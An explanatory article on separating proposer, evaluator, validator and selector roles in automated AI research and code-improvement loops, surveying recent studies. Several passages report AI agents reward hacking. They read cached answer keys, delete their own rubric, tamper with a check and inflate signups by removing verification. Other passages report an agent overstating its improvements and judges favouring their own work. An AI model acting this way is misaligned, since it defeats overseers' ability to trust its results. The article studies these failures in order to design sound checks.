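# Separating the proposer, evaluator, validator and selector in automated research and code improvement

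## What does an automated improvement loop do, and what are the four roles?

An automated improvement loop repeatedly proposes changes to a system, scores them and keeps some of them. The system may be a computer program, the prompt that instructs a language model, the training script of a neural network, or a scientific model of a dataset. In recent loops a language model usually writes the changes, often as a coding agent that can edit files and run commands. The literature is young. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 on AI systems that take part in their own improvement, and 74% of them appeared in 2026.

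*Rehearse* (2026) describes a basic loop from automated machine-learning research. In each round, the loop tries a change, completes a whole training run with it, and retains it only when a chosen metric gets better. The loop uses this metric alone to guide the search, check the result, and decide which changes to keep.

Larger designs divide that work among four roles. The proposer writes candidates, which are proposed changes or the versions of the system that contain them. The evaluator scores candidates during the search, and its scores steer later proposals. The validator checks a chosen candidate on evidence the search has not used. The selector decides whether the candidate replaces the incumbent, the version the loop currently keeps.

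### One round, from proposal to record

Suppose a team wants to speed up a sorting library (the numbers here are invented). An agent receives the library's source code and a log of earlier patches with their timings. It proposes a patch that switches to a simpler algorithm for arrays of fewer than 16 elements. A benchmark program then scores the patch by timing the library on 40 fixed arrays. The patched library takes 9.3 seconds, compared with 10.0 for the current version, called the incumbent. A validator then runs the patched library through 500 correctness tests that the agent has never seen, including empty arrays, arrays full of duplicates, and arrays where equal items must keep their original order. A fixed rule selects the patch for merging if it is at least 3% faster and passes every hidden test. This patch meets both conditions, so the patched library becomes the new incumbent.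 The loop records the patch, its timing and the decision, and the next round begins.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) expresses the selection step as a formula. Let Θₜ₋₁ be the incumbent system before round t, and let Aₜ be 1 if the selector accepts the candidate and 0 otherwise. The new incumbent Θₜ is the candidate when Aₜ = 1 and remains Θₜ₋₁ when Aₜ = 0, so a rejected candidate leaves the system unchanged.

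Real loops add steps but keep roughly this order. *Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026) describes a loop that repairs an agent that answers questions about long chat histories. Each round starts with a diagnosis, in which the loop runs the agent on 50 questions, sorts the failures by cause and picks the most common cause it can repair. A language model then writes a repair, such as new text for the agent's prompt. The repair must pass mechanical checks of its code, a scored test on the same 50 questions, and a check on 100 other questions, where accuracy must not fall. Over five runs, the model wrote 44 repairs. The mechanical checks removed 1, the 50-question test removed 27, the 100-question check removed 2, and the loop promoted the remaining 14.

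The last check made a large difference to the measured gain, although it appears to do almost nothing by those counts. In an earlier run, accuracy rose by 18 percentage points on the questions that guided the repairs but by only 4 points on the held-out ones.

The record matters because the next proposal starts from it. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), the proposing agent receives the full source code of the best version so far, along with the code difference, the scores, and the decision to keep or discard the change from every earlier round. The loop reverts discarded changes on disk, so each new proposal builds on the incumbent. Some loops record more outcomes than "kept" or "discarded". *EvoCast* (2026), a loop that evolves forecasting models, has a separate class for unstable improvements, which it records as weak positive evidence without replacing the incumbent.

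### What each role receives, produces and may change

The proposer receives the incumbent, the record and the evaluator's feedback and produces a candidate. It may change only the parts of the system that the loop's designers have opened to editing. In the sorting example, it may edit the library's source files but not the benchmark program or the merge rule. *Infinity Machine* (2026), a self-improving research agent, enforces such a limit with a mechanical check that an edit touches only permitted paths and at most 12 files.

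A proposer can consist of several agents, so the number of agents in a loop may not match the number of roles. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes a Researcher that writes a training script, a Code Fixer that repairs the script before it runs, and a Criticizer that suggests a new direction when progress stalls. All three help produce the candidate, and none can alter the evaluator.

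The evaluator receives a candidate and something to test it on, and produces a score, sometimes with a diagnosis of what went wrong. It does not directly change the system. Chen, Wang and Qu define an evaluator broadly as any mechanism that maps a candidate to a signal of quality, such as a proof checker, a test suite, a learned reward model, a language model, a written rubric or a human rater. They reserve "verifier" for evaluators with a guarantee of soundness and "judge" for learned or prompted evaluators without one.

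The validator checks a candidate that the search has already chosen, using tasks or criteria that the proposer has not seen. It produces a verdict or a measurement and may not change the system or the tests. *Reimagining computational quantum research with AI scientists* (2026) gives this job to an agent that starts only after a run has finished. The agent receives the code, logs, data, figures and final report, and traces the plotted values back to the saved data and the code that computed them. It also has the evaluation criteria, which none of the agents that plan, execute and criticise the work receive during the run.

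The selector receives the scores and verdicts and decides whether to keep the candidate. It may change only which version is the incumbent. Its condition for keeping a candidate is the acceptance rule, which many papers call a gate. In *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026), the rule accepts a candidate if its loss, a measure of error, is strictly lower than the lowest loss so far. *Infinity Machine* rejects a candidate if its score falls by more than 0.03 on either the tasks open to the search or the held-out tasks, or if its cost exceeds 1.5 times the incumbent's. It sends any gain larger than 0.3 to a person for review, presumably because a jump of that size is more often a measurement fault than a discovery.

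### Where evaluation ends and validation begins

The evaluator and the validator differ in where their results go. Both run a candidate on some tasks and return a result, and the same test program could serve either purpose. The evaluator's scores go back into the search, where they shape the next proposal or the choice of a version to build on. The validator's evidence must go only to the selector or to the people who read the final result. If it reaches the proposer, the validator is acting as a second evaluator, and the loop has no validator.

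Suppose a patch to the sorting library fails hidden test 212, which contains missing values. The agent learns very little about the test if the log entry is just "rejected", but if the entry includes the array and the wrong output, the agent can fix that one case, and test 212 then helps guide the search. After many such entries, a patch that passes all 500 tests shows mainly that the agent has fixed the cases shown in the log.

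*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) writes the score of a candidate c as r(c) = u(c) + e(c), where u(c) is the candidate's true quality on the tasks that matter and e(c) is the error in the score. A search that favours high r favours both high u and high e, and the two can't be separated from r alone. A fresh measurement also has an error, but the search has had no chance to favour candidates whose scores that error raises.

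The scores that guide the loop are the development signal, and the independent assessment is the audit. The audit's tasks must be held out, which means that nobody has used them to write, choose or tune a candidate. Its grader must also not share the systematic errors of the judge that guided the search, and hiding the tasks does not by itself ensure this.

Even an accept-or-reject decision reveals a little about the held-out set, so each decision makes the set somewhat less reliable for later ones. Nakajima uses the same 100 held-out questions once for every candidate that reaches them. In one run, the loop promoted six repairs in succession, so the later ones built on versions that had already passed those questions. Nakajima warns that this raises the chance of a false positive. The run ended one percentage point above its starting accuracy.

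In machine learning, developers commonly consult a validation set while they are still making choices, so the word "validation" does not reliably identify the validator's evidence. Gao and colleagues, for example, keep a "validation pool" of 200 examples for each dataset. Every round draws on the pool, and the outcomes enter the history that the proposer works from. The pool is therefore the evaluator's evidence, and the validator's evidence is a further 300 examples used only as a test set.

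*JET* (2026), which evolves a judging program, uses three sets of data. It uses loss on the training set to pick the version to build on next, and loss on a private validation set to pick the final candidate once the search budget has run out. The third set is only for reporting. It is needed because the winning candidate may have done well on the validation set partly by luck, so its score there isn't a fair measure of its performance. Splitting the data this way makes each part small. *Veritas* (2026) split 89 usable tasks from one benchmark into 43 for fitting, 19 for validation and 27 for the final test, and ran its loop for 32 rounds on the first two groups only.

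When the proposer can open files, keeping the evidence separate also requires technical safeguards. *Mara Chain* (2026) uses a coding agent as the proposer and installs a guard that blocks the agent from reading validation run records.

### Who or what can fill a role

A role is a job in the loop, and one model can do several. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) trains a single model to generate a web page, criticise it and then refine it, with a different context for each step. *What Is Missing* (2026) uses one language model for both acting and judging by switching the instructions.

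Ordinary code can also fill a role in place of a model. In the sorting library, only the proposer is a language model. The evaluator is a timing program, the validator is a test suite, and the selector is an if-statement.

People can also hold these roles. In *SciDER* (2026), a system for data-centred research, a critic issues a verdict of "pass" or "revise", which becomes final once it is approved by a domain expert in interactive use, or by a second agent when the system runs unattended. Chen, Wang and Qu sort loops by how people are involved. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, the signal is automatic, and people audit the outcomes and control deployment. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes without human review.

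Names for these roles vary between papers. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides program evolution into "govern", "propose" and "judge". Its judge's test code is private, but the judge's scores enter the history that shapes later proposals, so it is an evaluator. The Judge agent in the quantum-research system grades finished work, so it is a validator.

| Name in the source | Source | Corresponding role |
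|---|---|---|
| Solver | Gao and colleagues | None: the system under improvement |
| Proposer | Gao and colleagues | Proposer |
| Gate | Gao and colleagues | Evaluator and selector together |
| Improver | Chen, Zhu and Zheng | Proposer |
| Development signal | Chen, Zhu and Zheng | The evaluator's scores |
| Audit | Chen, Zhu and Zheng | The validator's check |
| Generator, Refiner | *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* | Proposer |
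| Critic | *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* | Evaluator |
| Judge | *Reimagining computational quantum research with AI scientists* | Validator |
| Propose | Ai and colleagues | Proposer |
| Judge | Ai and colleagues | Evaluator |
| Govern | Ai and colleagues | Selector, where it picks the candidate to build on |

### When the score is wrong

Many tasks have no test suite, so loops often rely on a model judge, which is a language model or other learned scorer that serves as evaluator or validator. The judge's false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers or bad candidates it accepts, can rise while a loop runs. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe an experiment by Chenyu Zhou in which a model's own judge accepted 72% of its answers at first and 94% later, while accuracy on a hidden check stayed at 20%. If the judge and the hidden check graded the same answers, the judge accepted at least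 52 of every 80 wrong answers at the start and at least 74 of every 80 at the end.

Reward hacking is raising the measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) reports a case from loops in commercial use, where agents found and read cached answer keys in their working environment. Their pass rate was 100%, but their true capability was 68%.

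The same thing could happen with the sorting library. An agent could write a patch that stores the sorted versions of the 40 benchmark arrays and returns the stored copy when given one of those arrays. The benchmark time drops sharply. Every hidden test still passes, because the stored answers are correct and all other arrays go through the old code. The rule merges the patch, and the library is now slightly slower for its users because it first has to check each new array against the benchmark arrays. This is a false acceptance, meaning that the loop has kept a candidate that is no better than the incumbent. The hidden tests cannot catch it because they check only correctness. To catch it, the validator would have to time the library on arrays from outside the benchmark.

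## Why not let one agent propose, score and accept its own changes?

The agent that patches the sorting library could also write the benchmark, run it and merge its own patch. This would be simpler to build and cheaper to run, but there are three arguments against it: a judge favours its own work, a search finds the errors in the score that guides it, and an agent that controls every step can carry a bad change through alone.

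### A judge favours its own work

Self-preference is hard to measure because a model that ranks its own answer first may be right. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, get round this by holding the answer fixed and changing the judge. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family each answered 620 clinical questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, in random order and without seeing who wrote them. The bias of model j on question q is

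D(j, q) = (mean rank the other seven judges give j's answer) − (rank j gives its own answer).

Rank 1 is best, so a positive D means the model favours its own answer. If the others rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, D is 2.

All eight models favoured their own answers. The mean bias was 1.22 places out of a possible seven, ranging from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Showing the judges who wrote each answer slightly reduced the bias, from 1.24 to 1.15 on a subset of 200 questions, so the bias does not depend on author labels. The models may favour the style and kinds of evidence they would use themselves.

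Poor judging could explain some of this. A judge that ranked at random would place its own answer at 4.5 on average, which would look like bias if the other judges put that answer seventh. This effect may explain part of the bias of the Qwen models, whose answers ranked last. It can't explain the bias of Claude Opus 5, whose answers ranked first overall, yet it still placed them 0.97 places higher than the other judges did. A bigger limitation is that the experiment measures bias by comparing each model's rankings with those of other models. Because the physicians' review was incomplete, the experiment shows that each model disagrees with the others about its own work, but not which ranking is right.

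Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used tasks whose outputs a program can check. Twelve models judged their own and one another's outputs against yes-or-no criteria, such as "no commas" or passing a particular unit test. The researchers measured how often each judge marked failed criteria as met, then divided its rate on its own outputs by its rate on outputs from unrelated model families. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

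On the instruction-following tasks, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two were significantly above it. On the coding tasks, eight were significantly above 1. GPT-5's ratio was 20. It gave correct verdicts on 97% of all the criteria, but its few mistakes were disproportionately on its own failures. Its failed programs might be harder to detect, so the researchers grouped programs by how often all twelve judges assessed them correctly. GPT-5's ratio stayed above 7 in the three hardest groups. The ratio for GPT-oss-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model, dropped from 6 to about 1 in the hardest group, so difficulty may explain much of its apparent bias.

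Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that most measured self-preference is ordinary confusion. They take questions on which the judge's own answer is worse than a rival's and record how often the judge votes for its own. They then replace the judge's answer with another model's answer that is also worse than the rival's, and record how often the same judge votes for that one. They count only the difference between the two rates as self-preference. Over 37,448 comparisons, just 10.4% of the self-preference found by earlier methods remained.

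The bias that remained after the control varied between models. On a set of competition maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own wrong answers 33% of the time, but it voted for other models' wrong answers slightly more often. Qwen2.5 72B voted for its own wrong answers 54% of the time, and 20 percentage points of that remained after the control. Larger models tended to retain more of the bias. The models tested were one or more generations older than those in the medical study, so the 10.4% may not apply to current models.

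For an improvement loop, this affects the choice of remedy more than the problem itself. If a judge accepts bad work mainly because it can't solve the task, switching to another judge that can't solve it either will help little. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reports that harmful self-preference persists particularly on tasks that the judge itself does badly. In a one-agent loop the judge is also the proposer, so these are the tasks on which it produces bad candidates, which the loop most needs to reject.

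### Search finds the errors in a score

Suppose a checker wrongly passes one broken patch in 200. If its errors are independent, a loop that tries 400 different broken patches has about an 87% chance of getting at least one through. When a faulty patch that passes also scores well, the loop keeps it and builds later patches on it, even if the proposer wasn't trying to fool the checker.

Machine learning's long-standing defence against this problem is the split into training, validation and test data, which *JET* follows with its three sets.

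*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows how a search can adapt to a judge's errors. A small Qwen3 model answered grade-school maths problems and judged its own answers without seeing the solutions. Zhou then trained the model to prefer the answers it had accepted. The acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at 20%.

The judge could have become more lenient, or the answers could have become more convincing. To find out, Zhou froze the original judge and showed it wrong answers from before and after training. It accepted 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones, so the answers had changed. The later answers were shorter and cleanly laid out, with faulty arithmetic. In another control, Zhou rewarded answers for matching the true solution. The judge's acceptance rate then tracked accuracy, which rose by three percentage points.

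The size of the danger depends on how often the proposer is right. Let a be its accuracy, f the judge's false-positive rate, and m the share of correct answers that the judge rejects. Then

acceptance rate − accuracy = (1 − a)f − am,

which can never exceed 1 − a. At 20% accuracy the gap could reach 80 percentage points, and Zhou measured 74. Zhou had kept accuracy low by making the model answer without written reasoning. When a model of the same size could reason first, its accuracy was 84% before training and the gap after training was only 9 points. A loop is therefore most exposed on problems that its proposer usually gets wrong.

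The same model could judge well under a different procedure. It still accepted 72% of wrong answers when prompted to recompute the answer, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the candidate. In this case at least, judging independently of the candidate mattered more than using a different model.

Scores computed by ordinary code can be wrong too. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applied AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to evolve programs, to 67 mathematical problems. The search sometimes exploited gaps in the evaluator, which the user normally supplies, such as checking a condition only at sample points when it had to hold everywhere. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite a robotics study in which changes to a robot's skills repeatedly passed their tests, but the robot never succeeded at the target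 task.

### One agent can complete a bad change alone

Accountants have long divided a purchase among several people. The clerk who orders the goods does not also confirm their arrival and pay the invoice, so a dishonest clerk needs an accomplice. *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (Clark and Wilson, 1987) made this separation of duty a formal requirement for computer systems. Under its rule, a person who can certify a type of transaction must not be able to carry it out.

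Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder stated a related principle in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They recommended mechanisms that need two keys, held by different parties, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust can defeat the protection. Engineers of safety-critical software follow similar reasoning when they assign verification to a group outside the development team. NASA has run a separate facility for this since 1993.

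A proposer that can't accept its own changes can at worst waste a round of the improvement loop. If it can accept them, a bad change that it misjudges becomes the baseline for every later proposal. If it can also edit the evaluator, it can remove the check on its changes, as the optimizer in one production loop did when it deleted its own rubric.

A second role lowers the risk only as far as it catches what the first one misses. If a proposer submits a harmful change in 10% of rounds and a validator misses 20% of harmful changes, a harmful change gets through in 2% of rounds. The rate is higher if the validator tends to miss the same things as the proposer, which can happen even when they use different models.

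### What happened when a loop trusted its own reports

Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, ran a pilot experiment in which the same agent worked under three acceptance rules. The agent edited a website to get more visitors to sign up. A simulator calculated signups from the finished site's text length, page size and number of signup steps, and from whether it had a clear prompt to act. The agent could not reach the simulator over the network. Each rule had three runs of six cycles.

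The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles. The simulator showed no gain or a loss in 56% of them.

Under the first rule, the loop accepted changes based on the agent's own judgment. Mean signups rose from 33 to a peak of 95 and then fell to 77. In one run, the first three changes removed steps and rewrote the landing page, raising signups from 33 to 104. The next three added a customer testimonial, other promotional text and an email box. These looked like standard good practice, but signups fell to 91.

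Under the second rule, a separate, stronger model decided. It read the complete files, the latest edits and its own past verdicts, and it had instructions to reject by default. It accepted 40% of the changes that brought no gain, compared with 100% under the first rule. It also rejected 38% of the real improvements, and the site ended at 87 signups. Under the third rule, the loop kept a change only if the simulator showed a gain, and the site ended at 113 signups. The third rule made no false acceptances, but this follows from its definition and is not an experimental finding.

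Park and Choi then gave the loop a task whose requirements anyone could check in the files, such as an email field, exactly three steps and 40 to 80 words of text. The separate judge now made no false acceptances, but half the changes accepted based only on the agent's own claims still achieved nothing. The judge had failed on the first task because it had nothing to read that showed how visitors would respond.

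The first rule is a weak form of self-evaluation. It accepted any cycle in which the agent edited a file and gave a reason, and the agent never had to assess its work critically. The experiment therefore shows the harm in trusting an agent's claims, but not how well the agent could have reviewed its own work if pressed. The gaps also depend in size on the simulator's weights, which the researchers chose, and three runs per rule are too few to estimate the gaps precisely.

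### Self-reflection against a dedicated evaluator

In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reference-less Automatic Code Validation and Refinement*, Vo, Paulovicks and Sheinin (2025) asked models to review their own work. Three models wrote Bash scripts for 150 tasks, in three sets of 50. In one arrangement, the model criticised and revised its own script. In another, a dedicated evaluator criticised the script and sent its feedback to the writer. The researchers then ran the scripts to see whether they worked.

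| Model | Task set | First attempt | Self-reflection | Dedicated evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Bash-1 | 86% | 84% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | Bash-2 | 72% | 76% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | Bash-3 | 68% | 72% | 74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Bash-1 | 68% | 74% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Bash-2 | 52% | 64% | 76% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Bash-3 | 46% | 52% | 50% |
| Mistral Large | Bash-1 | 76% | 76% | 80% |
| Mistral Large | Bash-2 | 66% | 70% | 76% |
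| Mistral Large | Bash-3 | 54% | 58% | 58% |

The dedicated evaluator beat self-reflection in six of the nine comparisons, tied in one and lost in two. Both losses were with Llama, on the generic commands of Bash-1 and the advanced language constructs of Bash-3. Each was by two percentage points, or one task, the same margin as GPT-4o's win on Bash-3. Averaged over all nine comparisons, accuracy was 65% for the first attempt, 70% with self-reflection and 73% with the dedicated evaluator, so self-reflection accounted for more than half of the total gain.

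Even the remaining three points may not come from separation, because the dedicated evaluator also followed a more thorough procedure. It listed the task's requirements, described what the script did and compared the two. It also translated the script into plain pseudocode to check its logic. Vo and colleagues did not give the self-reflecting agent the same procedure, so their comparison cannot show whether the gain came from the procedure or from using a separate evaluator.

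### When one agent is enough

Separation takes more computation and time. A model judge adds at least one call per candidate, a panel of five adds five, and the loop has to wait for them. Pombal and colleagues found that such a panel reduces self-preference but does not remove it. It is unclear how the extra computation and delay compare with the errors prevented. Park and Choi registered a hypothesis about cost but did not test it.

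A separate judge can also lack context. In the website experiment, the judge rejected two rewrites because it inferred that they had broken some links, although the simulator measured gains of 15 and 16 signups. The agent that made the edits might have been able to explain them. A strict rule that requires a measured gain from every change also blocks tidying that leaves the score unchanged, and changes that lower the score at first but would allow a larger gain later.

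The case for a single agent is strongest where an executable test can determine whether a change is an improvement. In a geometrical example from *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), AlphaEvolve rewrites a function that proposes the centres of a set of shapes, and a fixed program computes the radius they achieve. Once that program is correct, the proposal code can use any method, from fixed patterns to random search, and a model judge's opinion of the code would add no useful information beyond the radius. The proposer can run the checker any number of times, provided it can't edit it. A mathematician still has to design the checker, so even this loop has a separate evaluator, though one that takes little compute to run.

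Park and Choi likewise think a separately run evaluator is not worth building for short, one-off jobs whose result anyone can check from the output. They also cite EvilGenie, a 2025 study of coding agents by Gabor and colleagues, in which a model judge that read the agents' work detected most cheating and hidden tests added little.

These conditions fail when the test measures only part of the goal. In the website experiment, the agent removed the email verification step for new users. Simulated signups rose, so a rule based on the simulator would keep the change. The model judge rejected the change because it would inflate the signup count with unverified users.

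## How do working systems divide the four roles?

### AlphaEvolve and FunSearch

In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, the user writes the evaluator before the search begins (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). The user supplies a starting program and a scoring function that takes a solution and returns one or more numbers to maximise. The user also marks the blocks of code that the system may rewrite, and the scoring function lies outside those blocks.

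In each round, the system draws a parent program and several others, which serve as inspiration, from a database of earlier programs. It puts these into a prompt with their scores and any background the user has provided. Language models then write a change as a set of search-and-replace edits. The 2025 experiments used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which produced candidates quickly, and Gemini 2.0 Pro, which was slower but occasionally made better suggestions. The evaluator runs the edited program, often on easy tests first to drop poor candidates early. The system then adds the program to the database with its score.

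The database is the selector, and it keeps many programs instead of a single incumbent. Its design borrows from MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best program of each kind, and from island models, in which several populations evolve largely apart. The kinds can be based on program length or complexity, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026). These rules preserve variety, which is useful because a program with a mediocre score may contain an idea that a later program can use. Results were worse when Novikov and colleagues gave the models the same starting program every time instead of drawing on the database.

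In AlphaEvolve's experiments on matrix multiplication, the proposer could change the search program but not the score. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers by the school method and 49 by a method Volker Strassen published in 1969. AlphaEvolve started from a standard program that searches for such methods by gradient descent. It rewrote the program's optimiser, its random starting values and even its loss function, the error the program tries to reduce. The score depended on the number of multiplications in the method found. The evaluator also rounded every entry of a solution to the nearest whole or half number, so an approximate solution could not pass as an exact one.

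The search found a way to multiply complex-valued matrices using 48 multiplications, the first improvement in this setting in 56 years. The search also beat the best known results for 13 other matrix sizes. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. Those comparisons date from May 2025. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system that also evolves programs with language models, has since matched or beaten AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

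AlphaEvolve has no validator of its own. A mathematical construction that passes an exact check hardly needs one, but Google's engineering uses did, and engineers arranged a different check for each:

- **Data-centre scheduling.** A simulator replayed past workloads to score candidates. Engineers then tested the winning rule on recent workloads that the search had not used. After deployment, it recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources that would otherwise have sat idle.
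- **Matrix code for training Gemini.** Half of the input shapes collected from users guided the search, and the other half tested the result. The code ran 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.
- **Attention code.** The loop compared each candidate with the original on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. It ran 32% faster.

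Users can also make a language model part of the evaluator by having it grade qualities that are hard to measure with code, such as simplicity, and adding those grades to the score.

Writing a good scoring function can take a long time. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The evaluator therefore changes during a project, but people make the changes. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* describes a commercial version in which the user still specifies the metrics.

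*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2024) introduced FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, which paired language models with automatic scoring on a smaller scale. FunSearch evolved a single Python function of up to 10 or 20 lines, needed a test that took no more than 20 minutes on one processor, and drew millions of samples from small models. AlphaEvolve can evolve files of hundreds of lines, spend hours on one evaluation and succeed with thousands of samples. FunSearch still found new mathematical objects, as well as rules for algorithms that must handle each item as it arrives.

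### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the proposer is also the system being improved. It starts as a simple coding agent made of a language model, a command-line tool and a file editor. The agent edits the code around the model, such as its tools and workflow, while the model's weights stay fixed. The edited agent can then make further edits. The system is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help, but it uses benchmark tests instead of proof.

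Each run had 80 rounds. In each round, a fixed rule picks a parent from an archive of agents. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs, decides which feature to add and writes it into its own code, which creates a new agent. The new agent first attempts 10 tasks, to show that it can still edit code, and then 50 more. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from existing Python projects, an agent continues to 200 tasks in total if it solves more than 40% of the first 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive.

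The archive keeps every agent that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent. An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it has, but never reaches zero. The agents cannot change the archive or this selection rule. On SWE-bench, two ancestors of the final best agent scored lower than their parents. A rule that accepted only changes that raised the score would have discarded both.

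Over the run, the share of SWE-bench tasks solved rose from 20% to 50%. Among other changes, the agents learned to edit part of a file instead of replacing all of it. They also learned to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best, which puts a small evaluator inside the proposer, but the benchmark still scores the result.

The main weakness is that the same tasks guide the search and supply the headline scores. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose 24 points on the 50 tasks used in the search (from 14.0% to 38.0%), but only 16.5 points on the full benchmark (from 14.2% to 30.7%). The gain was probably smaller still on the unseen tasks alone, because the full benchmark includes the original 50.

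After the runs, Zhang and colleagues tested each winner on the benchmark that its search had not used. The agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. This is good evidence that it had become a better programmer in general. The agent evolved on Polyglot improved only from 20.0% to 24.5% on SWE-bench. These tests served as validation, but their results did not affect which agents the loop kept.

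In one of two comparison runs, the original agent made all the changes, and progress soon levelled off. In the other, the loop kept only the latest working agent, and a bad change made later improvements harder. This suggests that a better proposer and a selector that can return to older versions both contribute to the gains.

The benchmark lies outside the code that an agent is meant to edit, although one agent in a side experiment tampered with a check that depended on that code. Later designs change other roles. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine changes the selector by using a measure based on an agent's whole line of descent. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, a system in which even the procedure for making modifications can be edited.

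### Google's AI co-scientist

Google's AI co-scientist uses a language model both to write hypotheses and to judge them, because no program can quickly score a new hypothesis about the cause of a disease. Every agent in the system runs on Gemini 2.0, and each has different prompts (Gottweis, Weng et al., 2025, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*).

A scientist describes a research goal. The Generation agent searches the literature and writes hypotheses. The Reflection agent reviews them, first without outside tools and then with web search, and may break a hypothesis into assumptions to check separately. The Ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs, using a simulated debate for the strongest ones, and converts wins and losses into Elo ratings, as in chess. Every hypothesis starts at 1200. In standard Elo, a player rated 200 points above their opponent should win about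 76% of the time.

The Evolution agent writes new hypotheses by combining, simplifying or extending the leading ones. It can't overwrite the originals, so a worse revision doesn't remove the better version. A Meta-review agent summarises common criticisms and adds them to the other agents' prompts. The scientist then receives a ranked list and chooses what to test.

Generation and Evolution are proposers, while Reflection and Ranking are evaluators. The tournament selects ideas for further work, and the scientist makes the final selection. However, one model, Gemini, fills all the automated roles, and the Meta-review agent gives the same feedback to the agents that write hypotheses and the agents that judge them. If Gemini overrates some kind of argument, both groups of agents may favour it.

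The average Elo rating across 203 research goals rose steadily during the search. This is weak evidence of better science because the ratings come from the system's own judge, and Gottweis and colleagues say the ratings are not based on independent ground truth.

Other tests show that judge's limits. One measured the chance that the Reflection agent scores a randomly chosen correct solution above a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. On a dataset built for the purpose, the agent scored 0.521 without feedback from the Meta-review agent and 0.597 with it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it scored 0.629 without feedback and 0.634 with it. Web search helped much more with judging novelty. The agent rated the novelty of already published ideas 6.14 out of 10 without search and 2.38 with it.

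Human experts also ranked answers from the co-scientist and three single models on 11 research goals, without knowing which system had produced each answer. They slightly preferred the co-scientist overall, giving it an average rank of 2.36, where 1 is best and random ordering would average 2.5.

Laboratory experiments provide much stronger evidence. For acute myeloid leukaemia, oncologists chose five drugs from the system's top 30 suggestions, and three of them inhibited leukaemia cells. The researchers then asked the system for drugs with no earlier preclinical evidence against the disease. Experts picked three, and one of them, KIRA6, had a clear effect. It halved the growth of one leukaemia cell line at 10 nanomolar, compared with 180 nanomolar for control cells without the disease. But two other leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so the drug was less effective against them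 than against the control cells.

Experts selected three of the system's proposed targets for liver fibrosis. Drugs aimed at two of them reduced fibrosis in lab-grown liver tissue without harming the cells. In another test, the system took two days to produce its top-ranked explanation of how certain genetic elements spread between bacterial species, which matched a discovery that a research group had made but not yet published.

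The laboratory can catch errors that every Gemini agent shares, which makes it a true validator. But it tested only candidates that experts had already selected, so the successes reflect the experts' judgment as well as the system's. Gottweis and colleagues suggest that a future version could connect to automated laboratories and learn from the results. The laboratory would then be an evaluator, and the system's final claims would need new experiments to validate them.

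### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

The study design for Anthropic's automated alignment researchers includes a final test. In a forerunner described on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, agents studied how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gave agents a broader set of problems, in which they had to find training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open-weight models, such as deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

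Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 work on each problem in parallel. They can read a survey of earlier research, one another's code and a leaderboard of scores. Their instructions name the evaluator's benchmarks but include none of the test examples. The data for a further, hidden benchmark belong to a separate user account, and the operating system blocks the agents from reading them.

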